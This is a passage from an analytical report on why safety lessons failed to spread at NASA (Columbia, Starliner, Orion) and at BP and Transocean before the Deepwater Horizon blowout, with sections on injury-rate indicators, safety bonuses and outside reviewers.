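Hindsight is a more general problem, because almost any accident in a vehicle with thousands of waivers will turn out to have a history of accepted anomalies, and nobody writes a history of the anomalies that stayed harmless. There was also some reason to trust the heat shield. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that tile failure would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 flights, with debris responsible for 40 percent of that risk. But their estimate covered only the tiles, and Columbia's fatal damage was to a wing panel.

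This objection weakens the claim that anyone should have foreseen the loss of Columbia, but it does not excuse the October 2002 review. Without hindsight, someone at that meeting could have found out that the ramp's design had changed, asked why the 99 percent estimate left out earlier losses, or pointed out that NASA was about to fly twice without knowing the cause.

### Starliner

NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the space station after the shuttle retired. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), ten thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed during its first uncrewed flight in 2019, after a clock error made them fire too much, and three failed during the second in 2022. NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that the investigations of those flights had often stopped at the direct cause or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly."

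In June 2024 NASA put two astronauts on board Starliner. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes in detail the independent investigation that NASA published in February 2026. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualified limits, and NASA accepted this risk for the crewed flight without resolving it. As Starliner approached the station, five thrusters failed and the spacecraft could no longer move forward. It docked only after four of them recovered.

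The organizational findings are also familiar. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the program was within six months of a scheduled launch date. NASA itself said it had let its goal of having two crew providers influence engineering decisions.

The outcome was better this time. NASA sent Starliner home empty in September 2024 and brought the astronauts back on a SpaceX capsule. The decision proved wise, because another thruster failed on the way down, and losing one more would have killed a crew. NASA also commissioned an independent investigation even though no one had died. But the program had at first investigated itself, and NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026. Damage of $2 million is enough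 for that classification, so it does not by itself mean that Starliner's failures were as serious as Columbia's.

Starliner is good evidence that NASA can still accept a known defect under schedule pressure, but weaker evidence that it never stopped doing so. Investigators in 2026 knew the Challenger and Columbia reports well and may have been quick to see the same themes in Starliner. They also blamed a newer problem, a hands-off contract that left NASA knowing too little about the capsule.

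Boeing replied that it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and "driven significant cultural changes." Isaacman said that NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until it understood and corrected the causes. He also defended the goal of having more than one provider, which investigators thought had encouraged NASA to take risks. So far NASA has let the schedule slip, and Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) reports that no astronauts will fly on Starliner until 2028.

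### The Orion heat shield

NASA faced a similar choice with Orion, the capsule for its Artemis flights to the Moon. When an uncrewed Orion returned from the Moon in December 2022, its heat shield had lost charred material in more than 100 places, a loss that NASA's models had not predicted. The shield for the first crewed flight, Artemis II, was already attached to its capsule. In December 2024 NASA announced that it would fly with that shield and change the capsule's re-entry path.

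Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, argued that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to predict it and was repeating the reasoning that had preceded both shuttle losses. NASA replied that it had traced the cracking to gas that built up inside material not porous enough to let it escape, and that engineers had reproduced the damage in ground tests. It also said that the cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature in 2022, so a crew would have been safe.

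NASA's case for flying was stronger than the one it made in October 2002 for flying despite foam loss, because this time it had investigated the cause before flying again and had changed the conditions of the flight. But the argument that a crew would have been safe on the previous flight is the kind of argument that misled NASA before. A safe return would not settle the dispute either, since the shuttle landed safely all six times it lost ramp foam before Columbia's last flight.

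## Reforms that did not reach BP's drilling operations

NASA lost Columbia in the same program it had reformed after Challenger. BP, by contrast, twice failed to pass lessons on to the operation that had the next disaster. The first failure followed a series of accidents in Scotland in 2000.

### The lessons of Grangemouth

BP's complex at Grangemouth, west of Edinburgh, had three serious accidents in less than two weeks. On May 29, 2000, an underground cable failed and cut power to the refinery. Workers had damaged it earlier while digging a trench. The power cut stopped the drainage pumps, and water flooded a service tunnel. Workers closed a drain on a steam pipe there so they could inspect the pipe safely, and nobody reopened the drain. Hot water built up in the pipe, which burst on June 7. Three days later, as operators restarted a refinery unit that the power cut had shut down, a wrongly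 fitted pipe connection from the 1950s broke and the leak caught fire.

The only person hurt was walking a dog 300 meters from the burst pipe and tripped over the dog. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated. According to HSE's *Major Incident Investigation Report BP Grangemouth* (2003), only luck prevented worse outcomes, and none of the accidents would have happened if BP had consistently followed its own policies. In January 2002 a Scottish court fined two BP companies a total of £1 million.

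Lessons had not spread well even within Grangemouth. Until April 2000, BP ran the site as three separate businesses in what HSE called "a loose federation," and the business that handled the pipeline from the North Sea was more careful than the refinery. HSE found no evidence that underinvestment or job cuts had contributed to the accidents, as some had publicly speculated, but it did find that the refinery tended to favor short-term savings in cost and time.

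BP's response at the site was impressive. It assembled what HSE called the largest audit team ever for a petrochemical complex, which did four person-years of work in eight weeks. *Lessons from Grangemouth* (Macnaughton and Watson, 2004), by two of BP's process safety specialists, said the site had acted quickly and effectively on HSE's two main lessons: to manage major hazards separately from everyday safety, and to measure how well it was doing so. They were describing their own employer, but HSE also reported a sustained improvement in how the complex operated.

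In October 2000 BP's chief executive told staff in the company magazine that BP would learn from Grangemouth. HSE sent BP its recommendations in February 2001. Several applied to the whole group, but HSE's request that BP share the findings covered only "the wider BP Group in the UK," presumably because HSE had no authority elsewhere. BP briefed its British sites, held a workshop and posted the lessons on its internal network. It also reported a global review of the condition of its plants.

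This did not change much in Texas. *Lessons Learned* (2011), part of the National Commission's final report on the Macondo blowout, recounts what investigators concluded after the Texas City explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP had not systematically reviewed its refineries worldwide to make the changes Grangemouth had shown to be necessary. The Baker Panel said that BP had "missed an opportunity to make and sustain company-wide changes." Posting a lesson on a network mostly helps people who already know they need it, and nobody seems to have had the job of checking whether Texas City had the same weaknesses.

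### A panel for five refineries

Because the Baker Panel was limited to BP's U.S. refineries, it could examine each one closely and make recommendations that BP could assign to particular managers. But this limit also meant that neither the panel's program nor the independent expert who later monitored it covered the company's wells.

Two incidents had already suggested that BP's problems extended beyond refining. In November 2003 a gas line ruptured on Forties Alpha, a BP platform in the North Sea, and flooded it with methane. It was a windy day and nothing ignited the gas. BP admitted that it had broken the law by letting pipes corrode. Oberon Houston, a BP engineer who was on the platform that day and later resigned, told the National Commission that the company concentrated on preventing injuries and neglected its equipment. In March 2006, ten months before the Baker Panel reported, a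 poorly maintained BP pipeline at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska leaked more than 212,000 gallons of oil. The leak may have gone unnoticed for five days.

The two accidents showed that BP's oil production business could neglect process safety much as its refineries had, which was a good reason to reform the whole company. Neither accident involved drilling, so they were not direct warnings about Macondo.

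### The Operating Management System

BP tried to reform the whole company by replacing its safety policy, Getting Health, Safety and Environment Right, with the Operating Management System, which gave much more attention to process safety. The UK Health and Safety Executive had praised the old policy's content, but the Grangemouth refinery had failed to follow it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that reporting to senior executives under the old policy had focused on personal safety, which weakened BP's ability to prevent the Texas City explosion.

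BP announced the new system in 2006, tested it in 2007 and began the main rollout in 2008. That April its chief executive, Tony Hayward, told shareholders that BP had begun to introduce it across all operations. By BP's account, the rollout was 80 percent complete in 2009 and had reached the Gulf of Mexico by December. But an interviewee told the Chemical Safety Board that the Gulf drilling group "had just started this year," meaning 2010. A completion figure like 80 percent does not measure how dangerous the remaining operations are.

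Several parts of the reform were written long before they were due to apply to the team drilling the Macondo well, which blew out on April 20, 2010.

| Measure | BP adopted or proposed it | Position at Macondo |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for assessing safety risks in projects | 2008 | Gulf drilling due to comply in June 2010 |
| Diagrams of the barriers against each major accident | May 2008 | Official rollout in January 2010; no record of use on this well |
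| Studies of major accident risk | June 2008 | Not done for contractors' rigs |
| Manual of drilling and well practice | October 2008 | In use, but BP first trained its Gulf well site leaders on April 14–15, 2010 |
| Process safety terms in the rig contract | September 2009 | Due to take effect in September 2010 |

The well site leaders, BP's representatives on the rig, most needed the manual because they supervised the work and coordinated the contractors. BP was training them less than a week before the blowout.

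Because of the delay in adopting the new risk rules, the Macondo team listed the well's risks using an older process called Beyond the Best, which BP had designed in 2001 to make drilling more efficient. The team estimated that losing control of the well would cost $1 million to $3 million and rated this as a "medium" impact. It seems to have been thinking of a hole made unusable by something like a stuck pipe, not of a blowout. For risks in this category, the team had to take further measures only "where cost beneficial," and it proposed none.

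In January 2010 a draft internal plan described these problems quite accurately. It found that the drilling group's lists often left out major accidents, no single person was accountable for managing risk, and staff understood little about the new system. The Macondo team completed its list later that month without correcting it.

### Studies only for BP's own rigs

BP knew that ordinary risk lists deal badly with rare disasters, and its major accident risk process was meant to solve this. Engineers were to estimate the likelihood and consequences of the worst accidents an operation could have, examine the controls against them, and show that the risk was steadily falling. When a contractor did the work, BP was supposed to try to do this study with the contractor's cooperation.

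In January 2010 BP named blowouts as one of the two greatest major accident risks in its Gulf drilling and placed the Deepwater Horizon in the high-risk category. But it carried out the studies and planned new controls only for rigs it owned. It owned one rig in the Gulf, Thunder Horse, and hired the rest. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the hired rigs accounted for most of BP's blowout risk.

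This is the clearest case in this history of a reform failing to spread. BP had a suitable method, had identified the hazard and had ranked the rig as high-risk, but it applied the method only to facilities it owned, and it did not own the rig.

A joint study might have drawn attention to a warning already in the files of the contractor, Transocean. In its report on well control in 2009, Transocean had named "riser unloading" as its biggest concern. This happens when gas or other fluid rushes up the riser, the long pipe between the rig and the seabed, and spills onto the rig. Transocean had recorded six such events in a year, and advised crews to treat every sign of trouble as real and shut the well quickly. Nobody can know whether a study would have changed what the Deepwater Horizon's crew did in April.

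### Contracts and the bridging document

BP had a practical reason to treat hired rigs differently, because it employed few of the people on them. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) describes how oil companies cut their technical staffs during the mergers of the 1990s and came to rely on contractors. At Macondo, contractors handled the rig, the cement and the drilling mud, monitored the well, and operated the equipment that could close it, while BP had most of the knowledge of the rock and the well's design. Only BP, as the company in charge of the well, could manage the safety of the whole operation.

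BP therefore had to extend its reforms to the rig through agreements with Transocean. They had agreed that Transocean's safety system would govern daily work, and that a short "bridging document" would fill any gaps between it and BP's. This was sensible in principle, because a rig's crew works for one oil company after another and would get confused if the safety rules changed each time. Transocean's safety manager for North America testified that a vessel can't run two systems at once.

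BP's policy was to amend existing contracts to support the new system, either immediately or on renewal. On September 28, 2009, it signed the 38th amendment to its 1998 Deepwater Horizon contract, revising the health and safety terms. The revised terms cited Getting Health, Safety and Environment Right, a policy BP had replaced the year before, and did not mention the Operating Management System or the drilling manual. An attachment listed stronger process safety requirements, including formal hazard studies, but these would apply only from the contract's renewal on September 18, 2010.

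BP's own policy allowed it to delay until renewal. The reference to the old program is harder to defend, because BP had already written terms for offshore rigs that included the new system and could have used them here. The mistake looks more like an oversight than a decision to resist reform, though the contract alone is not enough to be sure.

The bridging document dated from September 2008 and was five pages long. At its center was a table of six topics:

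- fall protection
- personal protective equipment
- travel
- general safe work practices
- incident reporting
- diving

Five of these concerned personal safety. Incident reporting could cover a leak or a loss of well control as well as a broken arm, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found nothing in the document that dealt specifically with preventing major accidents. The companies promised to form a joint safety team that would meet every quarter, but set no date for creating it. In February 2010 a team BP had assigned to check such documents found that most were out of date or poorly understood, and that many contractors' supervisors had a poor grasp of their own companies' safety systems.

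Relying on Transocean's system was more of a problem because Transocean did not use the most rigorous parts of it on the Deepwater Horizon. Its major hazard assessment for the rig, dating from 2004, rated a blowout as only a medium risk, partly because the rig had never had one. After the accident, Transocean's investigators acknowledged that other countries required a more thorough method. The company used that method where regulators required it, but U.S. regulators did not.

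In May 2008, almost two years before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the leaders of BP's Gulf drilling group watched a presentation on how to involve contractors in preventing major accidents, prompted partly by the Baker Panel. It proposed that BP go through each hazard with the contractor, draw a diagram of the barriers between the hazard's causes and a disaster, and agree on which company would look after each barrier. One slide said that BP's wells team was ultimately responsible for managing the risk. The Chemical Safety Board found little evidence that BP followed up on the proposals for contractors, and the lesson of Texas City did not change anyone's duties on the rig.

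### The kick of March 8

BP had a chance to find out whether its new system worked six weeks before the blowout. On March 8, 2010, oil or gas pushed into the well at about 13,250 feet, which drillers call a kick. The crew did not notice it for about 30 minutes, and 35 barrels of fluid had entered by the time they closed the well. In 2009, according to Transocean's figures, crews caught 84 percent of kicks before they reached 20 barrels.

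BP's drilling manual required staff to enter events like the March 8 kick in the company's incident reporting system, but nobody at BP entered this one. If they had, investigators would have had to look for underlying causes in how the work was managed, and set deadlines for fixing them, under the Operating Management System. John Guide, BP's operations leader for the well, later told BP's investigators that he "did not know that reporting this type of an incident was a requirement." He also said that such reporting was not the normal process in BP's deepwater Gulf operations, so the problem probably extended beyond one manager.

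BP and Transocean both responded to the event. BP's specialists studied the rock pressures and how well they had predicted them, and shared their findings by e-mail. They also recommended better communication between staff on the rig and in Houston. Transocean blamed abnormal pressure in a brief report that listed no corrective actions. Its rig manager wrote to Guide that the crew needed to get better at recognizing hazards.

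But neither company formally investigated why the crew had taken so long to notice the March kick. After the blowout, Guide called the crew's response to it "very poor" and said that the rig manager thought the crew had "screwed up." On April 20 the crew was again slow to recognize that oil and gas were entering the well, and people died in the blowout that followed.

Six weeks is a short time to correct a crew's habits, and recording the incident in a database might have changed nothing. But it would at least have shown people outside the well team how slow the response was. The incident is a convincing test of whether BP's reforms were working on the Deepwater Horizon, because recording it required no new equipment or money, only someone who knew the rule.

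Transocean failed to spread a lesson of its own in the spring of 2010. On December 23, 2009, one of its crews in the North Sea was replacing heavy mud with seawater after a pressure test had apparently shown that the well was sealed. The seal failed, and gas entered the riser. The crew closed the well in time, but the incident delayed work by more than 11 days and cost over £5 million. Four months later, the Deepwater Horizon's crew also replaced mud with seawater after concluding from a pressure test that the well was sealed.

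The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that Transocean had reviewed the near miss on a conference call in March, but only with North Sea staff. The company also prepared written warnings, but the version for the Gulf listed changes to a manual and left out most of what had gone wrong. The manager who should have forwarded it was on vacation when it arrived, and neither he nor his stand-in passed it on, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Transocean had also posted the warning on its internal document system, much as BP had done with the lessons of Grangemouth, but there is no sign that anyone on the rig saw it.

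### How good was BP's excuse?

BP can fairly say that it was still extending its reforms when the well blew out. It had chosen to go beyond the Baker Panel's assignment and had scheduled most of the missing pieces. A global company can't retrain everyone at once, and rushing might have produced a system that existed only on paper.

BP also had no obvious sign of trouble in the Gulf. *Lessons Learned* notes that its recent safety record in offshore drilling there was reportedly excellent. Reviewers surveyed Transocean's crew on the Deepwater Horizon in March 2010 and found it "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management, though 46 percent of those surveyed thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

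The good record is a weak defense, for the same reason that the shuttle's 87 safe flights were weak evidence. BP's own engineers still ranked blowouts among their greatest risks. The gradual rollout is a better defense, but it does not explain why BP revised the September 2009 contract without using terms it had already written, or why it left hired rigs out of its major accident studies.

A faster rollout also might not have prevented the blowout. The drilling manual applied at Macondo, and the team took it seriously enough to request 13 formal exceptions from it. In some of the requests, the team noted that the company's standards did not suit deepwater wells. BP later admitted that another of its standards had required a formal risk assessment of the cement, but nobody on the team appears to have raised this requirement. Mark Hafle, a senior drilling engineer on the well, told BP's investigators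 that he had no idea who was accountable for making sure the team followed BP's drilling safety standards. Grangemouth also had good policies that people did not follow. If the Operating Management System had arrived a year earlier as another set of documents, it might have made little difference.

### Was it decay?

Most of the reforms had not yet reached Macondo, so "decay" mostly does not describe what happened in BP's drilling operations. The closest example of decay is the 2008 proposal for working with contractors, which BP abandoned before it became a practice.

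The pattern of fading reforms may better fit an earlier part of BP's history. Grangemouth had also had a major accident in 1987, and HSE asked BP to find out whether safety had improved afterward and when it had deteriorated. BP replied that its audit team had reviewed past performance, but HSE's published account does not include the answer. It is plausible but unproven that reforms at Grangemouth took hold and then faded between 1987 and 2000.

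"Failure to spread" describes the years after Texas City more accurately than "fading," though BP was still trying to extend its reforms. Protecting the refinery program from budget cuts would not have made the Deepwater Horizon safer. BP needed to bring its reforms to the most dangerous operations first, whoever owned the equipment. In January 2010, it named blowouts as one of its two greatest drilling risks in the Gulf, but the process safety terms in the Deepwater Horizon's contract were not due to take effect for another eight months.

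## Safety measures and bonuses that missed the main hazard

The Deepwater Horizon had a low injury rate. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, executives were touring the rig when the well blew out, partly to celebrate that rate. BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, both relied heavily on injury statistics, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

### Why injury rates mislead

The usual safety statistic is the total recordable incident rate. It counts work-related deaths, and injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid, for every 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Gloves and handrails can lower the rate, but they don't affect whether the cement in a well will hold.

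Blowouts, like shuttle losses, are too rare for their number to be a useful measure of safety, even in a large fleet. If bad maintenance doubled each rig's annual risk of a blowout from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, a company with 130 rigs, about as many as Transocean had, would still have a 77 percent chance of a year without one, down from 88 percent.

Small accidents are more likely to predict large ones when both involve the same type of hazard. A crew that drops fewer tools will probably also have fewer serious injuries from falling tools, but it is much less plausible that the crew will be better at noticing gas in a well. Some safety managers believe that small accidents predict large ones, an idea that goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who argued in 1931 that minor and serious accidents have the same causes and occur in a fairly steady ratio. Researchers have struggled to replicate his findings,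 partly because they don't have his data.

The Chemical Safety Board lists several plants that had excellent injury records just before a disaster. A Phillips chemical plant in Texas had gone several million working hours without an injury that made anyone miss a shift before explosions killed 23 people there in 1989. In 2010, an explosion killed seven workers at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, a few weeks after it won a national safety award based on injury records. The list leaves out plants with low injury rates that never exploded, but it shows that a plant with a very low rate can still have a disaster.

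Safety specialists also distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm that has happened, from leading indicators, which measure the state of precautions beforehand. A gas leak is a lagging indicator, and an overdue repair that an audit called for is a leading one. Leading indicators can also measure the wrong hazard, so they are not necessarily better.

| | Personal safety | Process safety |
|---|---|---|
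| Lagging | Injuries per 200,000 hours | Leaks of oil or gas |
| Leading | Crew members' reports of unsafe behavior | Overdue tests of emergency equipment |

### What BP measured in the Gulf

BP had already been clearly warned about this. In 2004 its chief executive praised the Texas City refinery for its "best year ever" in safety because few workers had been hurt. The refinery exploded in March 2005. The Baker Panel concluded in 2007 that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable at its U.S. refineries.

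BP's leaders were still citing injury rates three years later. In July 2010, while oil was still flowing into the Gulf, Tony Hayward told employees that BP's safety record had been improving before the blowout. He cited fewer injuries, days away from work and deaths on site, and called the accident "a terrible exception to that trend."

BP did collect some process safety figures for the Gulf. Its managers there received a report known as the Maroon Book, and the edition for 2009 recorded 26 leaks from BP's own operations, 11 of them releases of flammable gas. This was an improvement on counting only injuries. But the book also had lines for three leading indicators that bore directly on major accidents, and BP reported no numbers for any of them:

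- overdue inspections and tests of equipment
- completed studies of major accident risk
- follow-up on the findings of those studies

The book did not cover kicks or the condition of the equipment meant to stop a blowout. BP left the overall process safety score for contractors blank, although contractors did most of the drilling. Senior executives and the board received a quarterly version covering BP's oil and gas production worldwide, but it included no targets for judging the results.

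The Chemical Safety Board also reviewed the performance plans of BP employees connected with the Macondo well, from the rig up to senior management. The plans included goals for injury rates and for tasks such as completing training and following regulations, but no goals for improving process safety. The vice president in charge of drilling at the time of the blowout said his plan contained several cost targets. Cost cuts had reduced the 2009 operating budget by about 10 percent. A predecessor testified to "incredible pressure" to reduce costs in 2008 and 2009, while his production targets rose significantly.

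A manager who neglected process safety could have met every goal in one of these plans. The plans don't prove that anyone at BP traded safety for a bonus, and one former vice president said he had tried to keep leaders from pressuring the well site leaders over cost and time. The problem extended beyond BP. Auditors who examined North Sea drilling in 2012 and 2013 found that companies there often compared wells by speed and efficiency and barely mentioned well control.

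### Transocean's doubts about its own indicators

In September 2009, seven months before the blowout, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, wrote to senior managers that he was "not convinced at all that we have the right leading indicators." He said the existing indicators were just different ways of counting incidents and had nothing to do with preventing them.

Newman suggested asking each rig's manager how many jobs had gone ahead without the crew first discussing the hazards. He expected them all to answer zero. He would then ask how they knew, which they could answer meaningfully only by going out on deck to look. That conversation would have been more useful than the number. But a discussion before a job helps only if the crew knows what could go wrong, and the Chemical Safety Board found that several of the Deepwater Horizon's written job plans were vague and omitted hazards specific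 to the well.

Transocean's bonus plan gave its executives little reason to fix the indicators. In 2009, 70 percent of a bonus depended on financial results, 20 percent on safety and 10 percent on building new rigs. The safety portion had three parts: the injury rate, a score for how severe each incident could have been, and the number of dropped objects that could have seriously hurt someone. None of these was specific to blowouts, fires or explosions.

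### How 2010 became the "best year"

For 2010, Transocean raised the weight of safety in its bonuses to 25 percent and dropped the separate measure of falling objects. Eleven workers, nine of them its employees, died on the Deepwater Horizon that year. In April 2011, the company told shareholders that 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance" in its history, as judged by its two remaining safety measures.

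The severity score works as follows. A manager gives each incident points for the harm it could have caused, from 1 for first aid to 30 for a death. The company adds up the points, multiplies by 200,000 and divides by the hours worked. As Transocean (2011) explained to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, incidents on the Deepwater Horizon received 383 points over 113,032 hours:

383 × 200,000 ÷ 113,032 = 677.7

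The rig's score was about 18 times the target of 38.0. But the other rigs had worked more than 40 million hours, and their combined score was 33.5. Including the Deepwater Horizon raised the fleet's score only to 35.35, still better than the target. Executives earned 100 percent of this part of the bonus for meeting the target and 150 percent for beating it by a tenth, with a sliding scale in between, so the payout was about 135 percent.

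| Safety measure | Target | 2010 result | Payout under the formula | Payout after the directors' change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Severity score | 38.0 | 35.35 | 134.8% | 134.8% |
| Average | | | 115% | 67.4% |

The formula gave deaths little weight. A death counted for about as much as four injuries that each kept someone off work for less than six months. With the same hours worked, 17 more employees could have died and the severity payout would still have been above 100 percent. The deaths of the two workers from other companies did not count. In the injury rate, a death counted the same as a cut that needed stitches.

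Transocean's longer record shows the same weakness. Its injury rate fell every year from 2002 to 2010, from 1.74 to 0.74. But employee deaths rose from zero in 2007 to two in 2008, four in 2009 and nine in 2010. Transocean grew through a merger in this period, so the number of deaths overstates the trend, but the merger can't explain why deaths more than doubled between 2009 and 2010.

Transocean's directors could override the formula. They had cancelled the safety payout for 2008 after two deaths, and all executive bonuses for 2009 after four. As Fortune's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011) pointed out, the company said at the time that withholding the 2009 bonuses would give executives more incentive to prevent fatal accidents. For 2010, the directors followed a recommendation from Newman, by then chief executive, and cancelled only the payout for the injury rate, keeping the larger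 one for severity. When regulators asked why, Transocean (2011) conceded that the directors "may not have applied" their discretion consistently.

Transocean's five top executives received $898,282 in bonuses, according to *Transocean's safety-bonus buffoonery* (Barr, 2011). About $336,000 of this was for safety, based on the individual awards Transocean listed. The rest was for installing new business software. The company had missed its targets for cash flow and new rigs so badly that the executives earned no bonus for either. After a public outcry, they said they would donate the safety portion to a fund for the victims' families, as Dittrick reported in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

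### What the crew survey missed

Transocean also asked its crews about safety. Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects ships and rigs, surveyed and interviewed hundreds of employees on shore and on four rigs. This review included the March 2010 survey that found the Deepwater Horizon "relatively strong." In that survey, 46 percent of the rig's crew thought some colleagues feared reprisals, and 15 percent said there were not always enough people to do the work safely, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the National Commission's final report on the spill.

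The fear of reprisals makes the favorable results less trustworthy, because people afraid to report a hazard may also be careful about what they tell a surveyor. The survey's final report raised a harder problem when it said that crews "don't always know what they don't know" and probably believed they understood all the hazards when they did not. A survey of the crew can reveal fear, overwork or bad manuals, but not a danger that nobody on the rig has recognized.

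### Indicators for process safety

In April 2010, the month of the blowout, the American Petroleum Institute published the standard on process safety indicators that the Chemical Safety Board had requested after Texas City. The standard covered refineries and petrochemical plants. An international association of oil and gas producers published a similar guide in 2011. Both documents sort indicators into four tiers, and British well operators later worked out how the tiers might apply to drilling.

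| Tier | What companies count | Example in drilling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the worst consequences | A blowout |
| 2 | Less serious releases | A narrowly avoided blowout |
| 3 | Times when operations went outside safe limits or a safety system had to act | Failure of equipment that monitors the well |
| 4 | The condition of safety equipment, training and management | Overdue repairs from a rig audit |

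Top-tier events are easy to define but too rare to be of much use to a single rig. Lower-tier events happen more often and can give earlier warning, but companies define them differently, which makes comparisons difficult. The British group also proposed counting exceptions to technical standards as a third-tier indicator. Under that proposal, the 13 exceptions that BP's team requested at Macondo might have drawn attention to the well.

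The Center for Offshore Safety, an industry group for deepwater drilling in the Gulf, published its first annual figures in 2015, covering losses of well control and large spills as well as deaths and injuries. The refiners' association that had honored Tesoro also began considering process safety data for its awards.

It is less clear how well these indicators predict accidents. In 2016 the Chemical Safety Board based its case for them mainly on accident histories and expert testimony, and it admitted that it made its own suggestions for Macondo with hindsight. The crew responded slowly to the March kick and again on April 20, which is some evidence for the indicators, but it is a single case. A convincing test would record lower-tier results at many sites and check whether sites with poor results later had more serious releases.

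Even a process safety indicator can be misleading if it measures the wrong function. Every week BP and Transocean tested the parts of the blowout preventer used in routine drilling. These tests could not reveal faults in the emergency systems, including a miswired valve and bad wiring in the two control units. A record of completed tests would have made the blowout preventer look ready for an emergency.

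### Can pay be tied to safety without gaming?

Critics of safety bonuses say that people will improve any number that affects their pay, whether or not safety improves. The easiest way to lower an injury rate is to report fewer injuries. The same objection applies to process safety, because a manager whose bonus depends on having fewer leaks has a reason not to record small ones, which are the most useful warnings.

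Transocean's experience supports the objection. The company required everyone on a rig to fill out a daily card describing something safe or unsafe they had seen. Crew members told the reviewers from Lloyd's Register that this quota produced pointless observations that buried the real concerns. They also said that safety meetings focused on how many cards people had submitted. Some hesitated to write cards at all, and one worker told investigators he had seen people fired because of them.

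The severity score also left room for judgment. Rig managers assigned the points, subject to company review, and until 2009 they could take mitigating factors into account. Without those factors, the 2008 score would have been 43.5 instead of 34.0. A score can therefore depend heavily on the people whose performance it measures. This doesn't show that anyone cheated, and Transocean deserves credit for ending the allowance even though the change made later scores look worse.

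Companies can tie bonuses to safety measures that are hard to fake, such as whether an outside inspector has seen the emergency equipment work. This is better than taking safety out of bonuses altogether, because executives would still be paid for profit and speed. A speaker at a 2012 Chemical Safety Board hearing recommended checking indicators against other evidence, such as surveys and accident investigations. Companies can also keep reports of near misses and small leaks out of pay decisions, so that nobody loses money by reporting them.

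A fixed penalty for disasters would also help. NASA's main shuttle contract required the contractor to pass safety "gates" before it could earn a performance fee, but Transocean left the equivalent decision to its directors. If the company had turned its decision to withhold the 2009 bonuses into a binding rule, its executives would have received none for 2010. Such a rule would be hard to game because a company can't hide a rig explosion. But it would take effect only after people had died, and in most years an executive who neglected the risk of a blowout would still collect the full bonus.

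## Outside reviewers, monitors and regulators

With indicators and bonuses, an organization mostly judges itself, but NASA and BP also had outsiders checking on them. How much outsiders can achieve depends on their access to people, records and equipment, whether they publish their findings, whether they can compel anyone to act, and how long their mandate runs. When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) urged BP to set up the Baker Panel, it asked the company to open its records and staff to the panel and to release the panel's report to BP's workforce and the public.

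| Outside body | Access | Publicity | Power to compel | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, NASA's standing advisers | Safety studies, plans and operations | Annual reports | None | Permanent |
| Shuttle Independent Assessment Team, a single review of the shuttle program | Shuttle systems and maintenance | Report in March 2000 | None | Less than a year |
| BP's independent expert | Five U.S. refineries | Yearly reports | None | At least five years |
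| OSHA, the workplace safety regulator | Inspections of the Texas City refinery | Public citations | Fines and repair orders, which BP could contest | Permanent, but its 2005 settlement with BP ran for four years |
| Chemical Safety Board | Investigations after accidents | Public reports | None over its recommendations | Permanent, if Congress funds it each year |

### NASA's advisers

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire in a ground-test capsule killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967. Up to four of its nine members could be NASA employees, though few were in the years before Columbia. Most of its support staff worked for NASA. The panel could criticize NASA every year, but NASA did not have to act on the criticism.

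NASA followed the Kraft Report despite the panel's 1995 warning about complacency. In November 1996 the panel reviewed the new single contract for shuttle operations and concluded that streamlining the program "has not inadvertently created unacceptable flight or ground risks." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later wrote that these passing grades proved temporary.

The panel may well have been right in 1996. The contract had been in force for about six weeks, too short for the loss of experienced engineers to have much effect. But the panel could only judge NASA's plan that early, and a manager could easily cite its review later as if it had judged the results.

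NASA set up the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team under Harry McDonald after the close calls of July 1999. The team could look at several years of cuts, and its findings closely matched those of the Rogers Commission 14 years earlier.

| Subject | Rogers Commission, 1986 | Assessment team, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Past success | Helped managers forget that the shuttle was still experimental | The program used it to justify accepting more risk |
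| Schedule | A rising flight rate compressed training and used up spare parts | Staff were told to cut costs while space station flights increased |
| Communication | Safety problems bypassed key managers | Messages failed to travel up from the shop floor or down from supervisors |
| Tracking problems | Weak reporting rules and trend analysis | Weak systems for tracking problems and waivers |
| Safety staff | Silent, and not independent | Not independent enough |

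McDonald ran a NASA research center, so his team was independent of the shuttle program but not of NASA. The team also had no continuing role. NASA formed another group, the Integrated Action Team, to turn the findings of McDonald's team and other reviews into a plan. That group recommended more openness, expert advice on removing barriers to communication, and "multiple processes to get the messages across."

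These aims were sensible but so general that NASA could work on them indefinitely without anyone being able to say it had failed. McDonald's team had also asked for an independent safety organization, and better communication is no substitute for that. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found the same communication problems.

The warning also does not seem to have changed what NASA told Congress. In September 2001 William Readdy, a senior official in its space flight office, testified that NASA had reduced the shuttle's risk "by more than a factor of five," according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. The team still deserves some credit, since NASA stopped cutting shuttle jobs at about the time the team reported. The team faced bigger obstacles, because it could not check on NASA a year later and nobody had to answer to it.

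### BP's independent expert

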